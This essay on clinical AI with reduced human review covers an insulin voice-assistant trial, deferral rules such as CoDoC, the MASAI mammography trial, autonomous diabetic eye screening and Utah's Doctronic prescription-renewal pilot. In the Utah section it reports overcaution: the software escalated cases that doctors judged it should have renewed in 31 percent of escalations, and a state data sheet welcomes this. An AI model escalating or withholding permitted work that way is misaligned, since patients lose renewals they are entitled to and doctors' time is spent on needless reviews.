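In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 patients at four Stanford clinics to two groups. In one group, clinicians adjusted insulin doses as usual. In the other, patients talked to an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day to report their blood sugar and insulin use, and the software told them what dose to take next.

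Patients using the voice software reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days. Fewer than half of the patients in usual care had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 81 percent of the voice group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25 percent of the usual-care group. Neither group had an episode of severely low blood sugar.

The software followed fixed rules based on professional guidelines and made no medical decisions of its own. Each patient's clinician had chosen the starting dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose. On Liu and Liu's scale this was A3, bounded delegated action. The clinician reviewed the plan once instead of reviewing every dose.

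The trial can't show how much time this saved, because no group used software that suggested each dose and waited for a clinician's approval. But the number of dose changes allows a rough estimate. The software changed doses 7.3 times per patient on average, and clinicians in the usual-care group changed them 1.6 times. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional 1.3 times. The usual-care patients probably waited mainly because clinicians rarely adjusted their doses, not because approving a change took long.

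If a clinician had taken a day to approve each of the software's 7.3 changes, the median would have risen from 15 to about 22 days. That increase is less than a fifth of the gap between the groups, which was at least 41 days. If each approval had taken three days, review could explain about half of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if approvals took even longer, for example if each change had to wait for the next appointment.

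The groups also differed in other ways. Patients with the voice software took their insulin as instructed 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the others, and the daily conversation may have helped them remember. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that blood sugar got worse in the usual-care group, which could exaggerate the software's benefit. The trial is decent evidence for frequent adjustment under a plan that a clinician has approved, but weak evidence that having a clinician approve each dose within a day would do much harm.

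### Why fewer reviews can avert more errors

A clinic can reduce these costs by reviewing only some cases, and if it chooses them well, it may also end up with fewer errors than if it reviewed every case. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 4 percent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40 percent of its errors, wrongly override 1 percent of its right answers and take three minutes per case. Software flags 20 percent of the cases as doubtful, and these contain 70 percent of the AI's errors.

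| | All 10,000 cases | The 2,000 flagged cases | The other 8,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 160 | 112 | 48 |
| Right answers that reviewers spoil | 96 | 17 | 79 |
| Net errors averted | 64 | 95 | −31 |
| Time for review | 500 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |

Reviewing only the flagged cases takes 100 hours and averts about 95 errors, while reviewing every case takes 500 hours and averts only 64. The AI is wrong in 14 percent of the flagged cases but only 1.5 percent of the others, where reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

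The example assumes that reviewers behave the same way whichever cases they get. They might pay more attention when the software is wrong in one case in seven than when it is wrong in one in 25. They might also override more right answers, because they would know that the software had low confidence in the flagged cases, and those cases would often be ambiguous. If they overrode more than about 6.5 percent of the right answers among the flagged cases, reviewing those cases would do more harm than good.

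The result also depends on the flagged cases containing most of the errors. If the AI is confident when it is wrong, they might contain only 30 percent. Reviewing them would then avert 29 errors, fewer than half as many as full review, and 280 errors would go unreviewed. In this example, selective review averts as many errors as full review only if the flagged cases contain at least 51 percent of the errors.

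Errors made with high confidence might also do more harm than other errors. Among the 8,000 unflagged cases, reviewers would catch 48 errors and introduce 79. Reviewing these cases would still be worthwhile if the errors caught were twice as harmful as those introduced and the clinic had 400 hours to spare.

### A rule for passing cases to a clinician

Researchers call it deferral when software passes a case to a clinician according to a rule. A sensible rule is to review a case when the harm that review can be expected to prevent, minus the harm from wrongful overrides, is greater than the cost. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong in this case, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Let *G* be the harm that a catch prevents, *L* the harm that a wrongful override causes and *K* the cost of the review, including any harm from delay. The clinician should review the case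 if

*p*·*c*·*G* − (1 − *p*)·*w*·*L* > *K*

With the rates in the example, and if all errors are equally harmful, review averts more errors than it causes when the AI has more than a 2.4 percent chance of being wrong. This threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's time. If the clinic is willing to spend five hours of clinicians' time to avert one error, a three-minute review is worthwhile only if it averts, on average, at least 0.01 more errors than it causes, which raises the threshold to 4.9 percent.

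The threshold for review should be much lower if a missed error is much worse than a wrongful override. If catching a brain bleed prevents ten times as much harm as a wrongful override causes, review is worthwhile even when the chance of an AI error is only 0.5 percent. Urgency raises the threshold, because waiting for a reviewer can harm the patient. A hospital might therefore let a sepsis alert summon a nurse at once but have a doctor check a suggestion to stop treatment.

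### Estimating which answers are wrong

The rule needs a value for *p*, and nobody knows exactly how likely the AI is to be wrong about a new patient. A simple method is to use the AI's own confidence and send every case below a threshold to a clinician. This works if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, uses a simple version of this rule. Vedadi and colleagues explain that when it can't answer a question, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

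A model's confidence is least useful for unfamiliar cases, because it can be close to 100% even for an image unlike any in its training data. Language models may also fail to request help, and GPT-5.2 usually failed to do so in the study by Guo and colleagues.

A threshold may also stop working when the model moves to a new hospital. Google ran its mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the data had shifted so much that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A hospital that skipped this step might send its radiologists far too many or far too few cases.

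An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a case differs from the training data, regardless of the AI's confidence. The simple X-ray model, for example, classifies lungs by their whiteness. If nearly all its training images scored between 2.5 and 7.5, a detector could send any image outside that range to a radiologist. The healthy lung from the new scanner scored 8, so a radiologist would review it.

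Real detectors compare many features at once and have to allow for harmless differences between patients. If they allow too narrow a range, they send clinicians many unusual but easy cases. Detectors also can't catch the model's errors on cases that look ordinary. After a change of scanner, a good detector might flag almost every image. The radiologists would then have too many images to review, but the hospital would at least know to stop using the model until someone had recalibrated it.

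Neither method accounts for whether the clinician would do any better. An image may be too blurred for either the AI or a radiologist to read with confidence, and passing it on may then achieve little. Learned deferral deals with this by training a second model on past cases to predict when a clinician is more likely than the AI to be right.

CoDoC, an early example that Google researchers published in 2023, uses a classifier's confidence score for a medical image to decide whether to rely on the classifier or hand the case to a clinician. Developers train it on past cases for which they have the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Suppose that when the score is close to 0, the classifier is right 99 percent of the time and clinicians 97 percent, but when the score is around 0.5, the classifier is right 60 percent of the time and clinicians 80 percent. CoDoC would learn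 to rely on the classifier for scores close to 0 and send cases with scores around 0.5 to a clinician.

CoDoC can do more than a fixed threshold. If a classifier often gives harmless calcium deposits a score of 0.9, CoDoC can learn that clinicians do better on cases with that score and pass those cases to them, despite the classifier's apparent confidence. But CoDoC uses only the score, not the image, so it would treat a high-confidence error on an image from a new scanner like any other case with the same score.

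On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' work by two-thirds. In tests on tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. Google DeepMind (2023) calls these medical settings hypothetical because the researchers applied CoDoC to old records. The clinicians in those records had read an ordinary mix of cases and might perform differently if they received only the difficult ones.

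With CoDoC, the clinician decides in place of the AI and doesn't have to see its answer, which can avoid automation bias. Other systems give the clinician more information. The language model described in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defers uncertain cases along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. These reasons could save the clinician time, but experiments on explanations suggest they might also sway the clinician towards a wrong answer.

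Newer work also covers when the AI should give a diagnosis. *DoC* (2026) presents a model that follows an emergency conversation and at each point either names a diagnosis or waits for more information. In a test on 60 conversations, the model was right 70 percent of the time after 30 percent of the dialogue, compared with 62 percent for a clinician. By the end, the clinician was right 90 percent of the time and the model 80 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, general models from 2026, were also more accurate than the clinician early on.

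Only one clinician took part, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the results suggest that whether the AI or the clinician makes the better decision can change within a single case. An ambulance service might use the AI's early guess to prepare the right equipment and leave the final diagnosis to the crew.

### How MASAI set the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simple form of selective review on about 106,000 women during routine breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, software called Transpara selected which women's mammograms would still be read by two radiologists.

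In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores. They first read each image without marks and then, if the score was at least 8, looked again with the suspicious areas marked. Leaving the other images unmarked reduced distractions. Radiologists were told to recall the 1 percent of women at highest risk, except for obvious false alarms.

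An early analysis of 80,000 women shows how well the scores separated them. About half of these women were in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The women with a score of 10 made up 7 percent of the group and had 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists found. Two radiologists read each of their images, while only one read the images with scores from 1 to 7. If each reading took 41 seconds, as in Norway, radiologists spent about 19 minutes per cancer found at a score of 10 and about 58 hours per cancer found at scores from 1 to 7. Low-risk images may be quicker to read, which would narrow the difference, but it would still be large.

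*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the reading workload and the cancers found at screening in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

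| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the new procedure, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. The researchers wanted to show that the procedure would not lead to over 20 percent more interval cancers. There were 12 percent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This met their goal, but it does not establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

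The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more.

Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the patients were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 68 in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of that increase was in high-grade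 cancers, which are more likely to become dangerous. The next rounds of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were only found sooner.

Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to make use of the bias that AI introduces, which may explain why fewer readings led to more detected cancers. They expected radiologists who knew the score to look harder at high-risk images and to be less inclined to recall women at low risk. The marks on suspicious areas may also have helped, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the score. It also can't show how the AI would have done alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

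The researchers counted readings but did not time them. At 41 seconds each, the 48,000 readings saved would come to about 550 hours. The AI group also had 83 more recalls, which at an hour each would reduce the saving to roughly 470 hours for 53,000 women. It could be smaller still if the remaining images take longer to read.

MASAI took place in one region with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Results from routine use elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, AI-assisted screening cut reading by a third and recalls by a fifth while finding more cancers. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same.

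### What the scores miss

MASAI's scores were very good at picking out the cancers that radiologists then found, but they may be less good at picking out the ones that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same software on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers found at screening but only 45 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 94 percent but left the second at 45 percent.

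Under MASAI's rule, most of the women who went on to have an interval cancer would therefore have had one reader instead of two. This is a real example of the problem of confident errors. It is less serious than the percentages suggest, because many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram or have not yet developed. According to Lång and colleagues, radiologists who look back at the earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 percent of cases. But if a programme had checked its software only against cancers found at screening, the update would have looked like a clear improvement, and staff would not have known that it was no better at flagging interval cancers.

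A programme could track this by having a second radiologist read a small random sample of the low-scoring mammograms. The result would also help it decide whether it could leave some mammograms unread. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 past mammograms to develop a method for choosing the score below which no radiologist would read a mammogram.

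How a programme divides the work between AI and radiologists also affects how much time it saves. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière pooled studies of different arrangements and found that using AI to decide which mammograms need more reading consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with AI in every case may save less, because radiologists must then settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader.

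One recent study went further than MASAI and left the low-risk mammograms to the AI. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists read only about a third of the images. Detection rose by 15 percent and recalls by nearly as much. In a programme like Norway's, a 15 percent rise in recalls would take almost one working year of radiologists' time, but reading a third as many mammograms would save more than four working years.

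## Tasks now done without a reviewing clinician

A few AI systems already complete a clinical task, or are allowed to, without a clinician approving each case. Other safeguards then have to replace that review. Screening for diabetic eye disease has the longest record, and Utah's experiment with renewing prescriptions is the most disputed.

### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens a person's sight, so most people with diabetes need regular eye tests. Many miss them, partly because the test usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist.

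IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the test into the primary care clinic. A staff member with a few hours of training photographs each eye twice, and the software prompts them to retake any unclear photograph. It then checks for signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels and spots of bleeding. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient repeats the test in 12 months. No clinician looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

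The FDA authorised the software in April 2018, the first time it had let a device make a screening decision that no clinician had to interpret. The main evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The software had to exceed 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, goals set before the trial. Specialists at an independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them (87 percent) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (90 percent).

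The authorisation also limits who can have the test. It covers people aged 22 or over who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and excludes pregnant women and anyone with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Clinics had to use one particular camera. These limits keep many unfamiliar cases away from the software, so nobody has to recognise them afterwards.

The software still makes mistakes on ordinary eyes. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the accuracy in the trial, the software would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 94 people who don't have it. A specialist will examine those 94, so the false alarms take time and cause worry but rarely do lasting harm. The 13 will be told they can wait a year for their next test. Retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for that test to find it in time, but not always, and some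 patients won't come back. The software also tests for only one disease, whereas a specialist might notice glaucoma too.

### What the eye-screening trials found

Without the software, patients often go untested. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to have the AI test during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to get a referral to an eye specialist and advice on why the examination mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group.

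That result was nearly guaranteed, because one group had the test on the spot and the other had to make an appointment. The more informative result is that 64 percent of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist, about three times the share in the referral group. Of every 100 patients with retinopathy, about 56 would see a specialist if the software found 87 of them and 64 percent of those went. Only 22 would if clinics referred everyone and 22 percent went. This comparison is rough, because the 87 percent comes from adults and the patients in this trial were younger than the authorisation allows.

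In a second trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* (2023), Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues studied 105 clinic days at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. On randomly chosen days, patients with diabetes whom the software cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour on those days and 1.14 on the others, an increase of about 40 percent.

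Neither trial measured whether patients kept more of their sight or compared the software alone with the same software plus a reviewer. Michael Abràmoff, an author of both, founded the company that makes the software. Still, the trials show that a test that needs no specialist can reach people who would otherwise go untested, a benefit that accuracy studies don't measure.

The company, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance to cover those errors. The AMA has asked developers of autonomous AI to do this since 2019. This division of responsibility is sensible because a family doctor can't check a retinal photograph well enough to answer for the software's reading of it, but can answer for whether a patient with an abnormal result got a referral.

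### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Renewing a prescription looks simpler than reading a retina, because another clinician has already chosen the drug. In January 2026 Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions through software from Doctronic, a health technology company. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

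A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If everything fits its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The company charges $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

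The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The software must pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, a possible complication or anything outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal.

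The agreement removes the reviewer in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month, and escalated cases |

The pilot starts at A2 on Liu and Liu's autonomy gradient and moves to A3. The state seems to have made the first phase stricter than the signed text requires. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it can leave the first phase. Other accounts also apply the 250 to each class, and some apply the next 1,000 to each class too.

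Ruling out rarer errors takes more reviews. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent. After 1,250 reviews with no dangerous renewal, the upper limit would be about 0.24 percent. If a single set of 250 were spread over nine drug classes, the average class would have fewer than 30 cases, far too few to show that renewing blood thinners is safe.

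The agreement also lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark, so Utah's officials will have to decide what results are good enough. The eye-screening software, by contrast, had to reach fixed levels of sensitivity and specificity.

### What 97 percent agreement means

Doctronic has reported no adverse events and 97 percent agreement with human doctors. The agreement figure comes from the first five months, when its own doctors reviewed every case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The 97 percent figure is the share of cases in which at least one of the two approved.

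This way of counting can only raise the figure, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had not approved. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved about six of the other nine. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 91 and queried them at the same rate as the first, both doctors would have approved only about 83 of the 100.

The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and both doctors could agree and all be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to work on its own, and asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

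The software passed 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet, which calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the software to approve more. Tuning it to match the doctors' judgements would be reasonable if those judgements were right, but it would also build any mistakes in them into the software.

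The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, covering January to September, which the radio station KUER published on October 22. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests and that the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, much lower than the 72 percent in the earlier data. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a recommendation, for instance because it couldn't verify the prescription.

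In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If the total was about 600, these were roughly 2 percent of it. In phase one, a doctor can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase three, a 10 percent sample would include only about one of the 13 on average, and the doctor would see it after the patient had the drug. Some of the 13 may have needed only a blood test, not a refusal.

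The pilot has shown more about how an AI performs with a reviewer than without one. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached that number by the end of September. About seven months into the pilot, Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

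In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board says it learned of the pilot only after the launch. The 11 members who signed the letter argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this judgement, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

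The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Its main reason for continuing was that a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal. That reason answers the demand for an immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about what happens when those reviews stop.

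Two weeks later, the state addressed the harder problem of information the software lacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a full health record also contains laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and doctors' notes. An old prescription might still look active even though a hospital stopped the drug last week.

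The office replies to critics that human prescribers often lack this information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors often have no records from a patient's other clinics. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record would shut out some of the people who most need the service.

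Comparing the software with ordinary practice rather than an ideal doctor is fair, but the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor with no records can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The pilot also treats long-term illness, where past records help most. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit with a doctor, and ask those who refuse why.

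The office also relied on excluding drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both need blood tests for safe use. The office itself proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, also on the list, be required to have recent laboratory results on file, answer questions about bleeding and see a doctor at around 90 days. It also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the board, lists the removal of one drug and outside checks on the company's data among the changes made.

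These changes are better than a general instruction to refer difficult cases to a doctor. As Jaiswal and colleagues write in a JAMA Internal Medicine critique, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An escalation rule can send a patient with poor kidney function to a doctor only if someone has measured it. Requiring the test before the renewal means that a missing result stops the renewal.

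The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, so the possible benefit is large. After about three months, the office's web page on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. There was also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were due in later phases.

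### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, patients can still sue Doctronic. The state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. This protects doctors from becoming the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe, but the name on a prescription is then almost no indication of who made the decision, since it could belong to a doctor who never considered the prescription.

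In May, the office found a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the first and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's presentation lists clearer terms on liability among the improvements, but in August Jaiswal and colleagues described terms that still capped damages and required individual arbitration. They also noted that the agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available. A patient would need those records to prove what went wrong.

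Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same piece, law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide. She considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval for one use quickly leads to many others. Her 2026 commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

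*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, have joined Doctronic in running pilots in Utah, and that two large health systems have signed on. Legion's software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals, consulting it earlier than it did over Doctronic.

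The federal government's role is less clear. The FDA regulates medical devices, while states license the people who practise medicine. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

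### Whether to license an AI like a doctor

An eye-screening device does one task, which a regulator can test. A language model that can discuss any symptom can't be tested this way, because nobody can run a separate trial for every question a patient might ask. States face a similar problem with doctors and deal with it by requiring training, examinations and supervised practice, then giving the doctor broad authority and taking it away for misconduct.

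In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors with AI will give better care than AI alone, so support for licensing doesn't depend on the answer. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania also favours licensing. According to TechTarget, he argues that medicine developed common standards to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners, and that AI which works like a clinician needs them too.

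Under the licence sketched in Utah's presentation, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state licensing division would then enforce standards as it does for doctors. Utah is also considering three alternatives: AI that works under a doctor's supervision, approval based on monitored clinical trials, and oversight throughout a model's life. ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

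Licensing a model would differ from licensing a doctor in several ways. A doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination, but a company can replace its model overnight, so a licence would have to cover a particular version or require new tests after each change. A fault in a licensed model could also affect everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. But a state could stop the model's fault everywhere at once by suspending the licence.

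The FDA opened a consultation in 2026 on how to test generative AI for clinical competence. A written examination would be a poor test by itself, because models have scored far higher on written cases than on real emergency patients. Testing should also measure whether the AI asks for missing facts and declines cases it can't handle. GPT-5.2 did badly at declining when Guo and colleagues removed the right answer from its options. A residency in real clinics could test both skills, as long as the supervising doctors recorded their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

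In *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, the American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician. The AMA presents AI as a tool that helps doctors improve care. Separately, it wants the FDA's oversight of generative AI to depend on the risk. Opposing licensing is compatible with this kind of oversight, since a regulator could require strong evidence for an AI without giving it a doctor's legal status. The AMA's objection to licensing has some force, because an AI has nothing of its own to lose if a state revokes its licence.

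### How the arrangements compare

The table sets the two existing arrangements beside a general AI with a licence, which remains a proposal.

| | Eye screening | Utah renewals | Licensed general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | One disease, two answers | About 190 drugs, renew or escalate | Potentially any complaint |
| Ease of checking the answer | High, because a specialist can examine the same eye | Moderate, but the facts that matter may be missing | Low, because many answers may be reasonable |
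| Reversibility of harm | A false alarm is easy to correct, but lost sight may not return | Varies from a useless pill to a serious bleed | Depends on the task |
| Escalation | Every positive result and every unreadable image | Cases that trip a rule, or when a patient or pharmacist asks | Not settled |
| Liability | The company accepts it for authorised use | Patients can sue, but the company's terms have tried to limit this | Not settled |

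Eye screening has the strongest substitute for a reviewer's judgement on unfamiliar cases, because it excludes many of them, rejects unclear images and sends every positive result to a specialist. Its weakness is that nobody checks negative results until the next test. Utah relies on a list of drugs and the patient's answers. This works for a drug that nearly everyone can keep taking safely, but much less well when the danger would show up in a blood test result that the software doesn't have. A licensed general AI would have to recognise unfamiliar cases by itself, the ability for which current tests provide the least evidence.

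Eye screening is easy to audit for bias because the software gives one of two answers, and a specialist can establish the correct one for patients of every background. It may help more by bringing the test to people who don't get to a specialist. Utah plans to study how its renewal service affects different groups of patients in later phases, but fewer than 600 completed renewals would be too few to compare small groups. The service may also miss people who can't easily photograph a pill bottle and answer questions online, and they would not appear in a count of its errors.

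Digital Diagnostics meets much of the demand for accountability by accepting liability for its software, while the clinic is responsible for referring the patient. Doctronic could do the same if it dropped every limit on claims and kept full records. Patients would still need a person to explain a refusal or a mistake. Clinic staff can do this for Digital Diagnostics' software, and Doctronic has its own doctors who can.

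Clinicians can also find and correct errors without routinely approving each decision. Specialists who examine referred patients find the eye software's false alarms, but its misses are found only if someone re-examines patients it cleared. Utah's monthly sample in phase three would include renewals that the AI approved with no sign of trouble, which a count of overrides would leave out. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month, a 10 percent sample would be 100 cases. At an error rate of 2 percent, doctors would expect to find two errors a month and miss about 18. That may be enough for them to notice if the software became much worse, but it wouldn't protect the patients affected by the missed errors.
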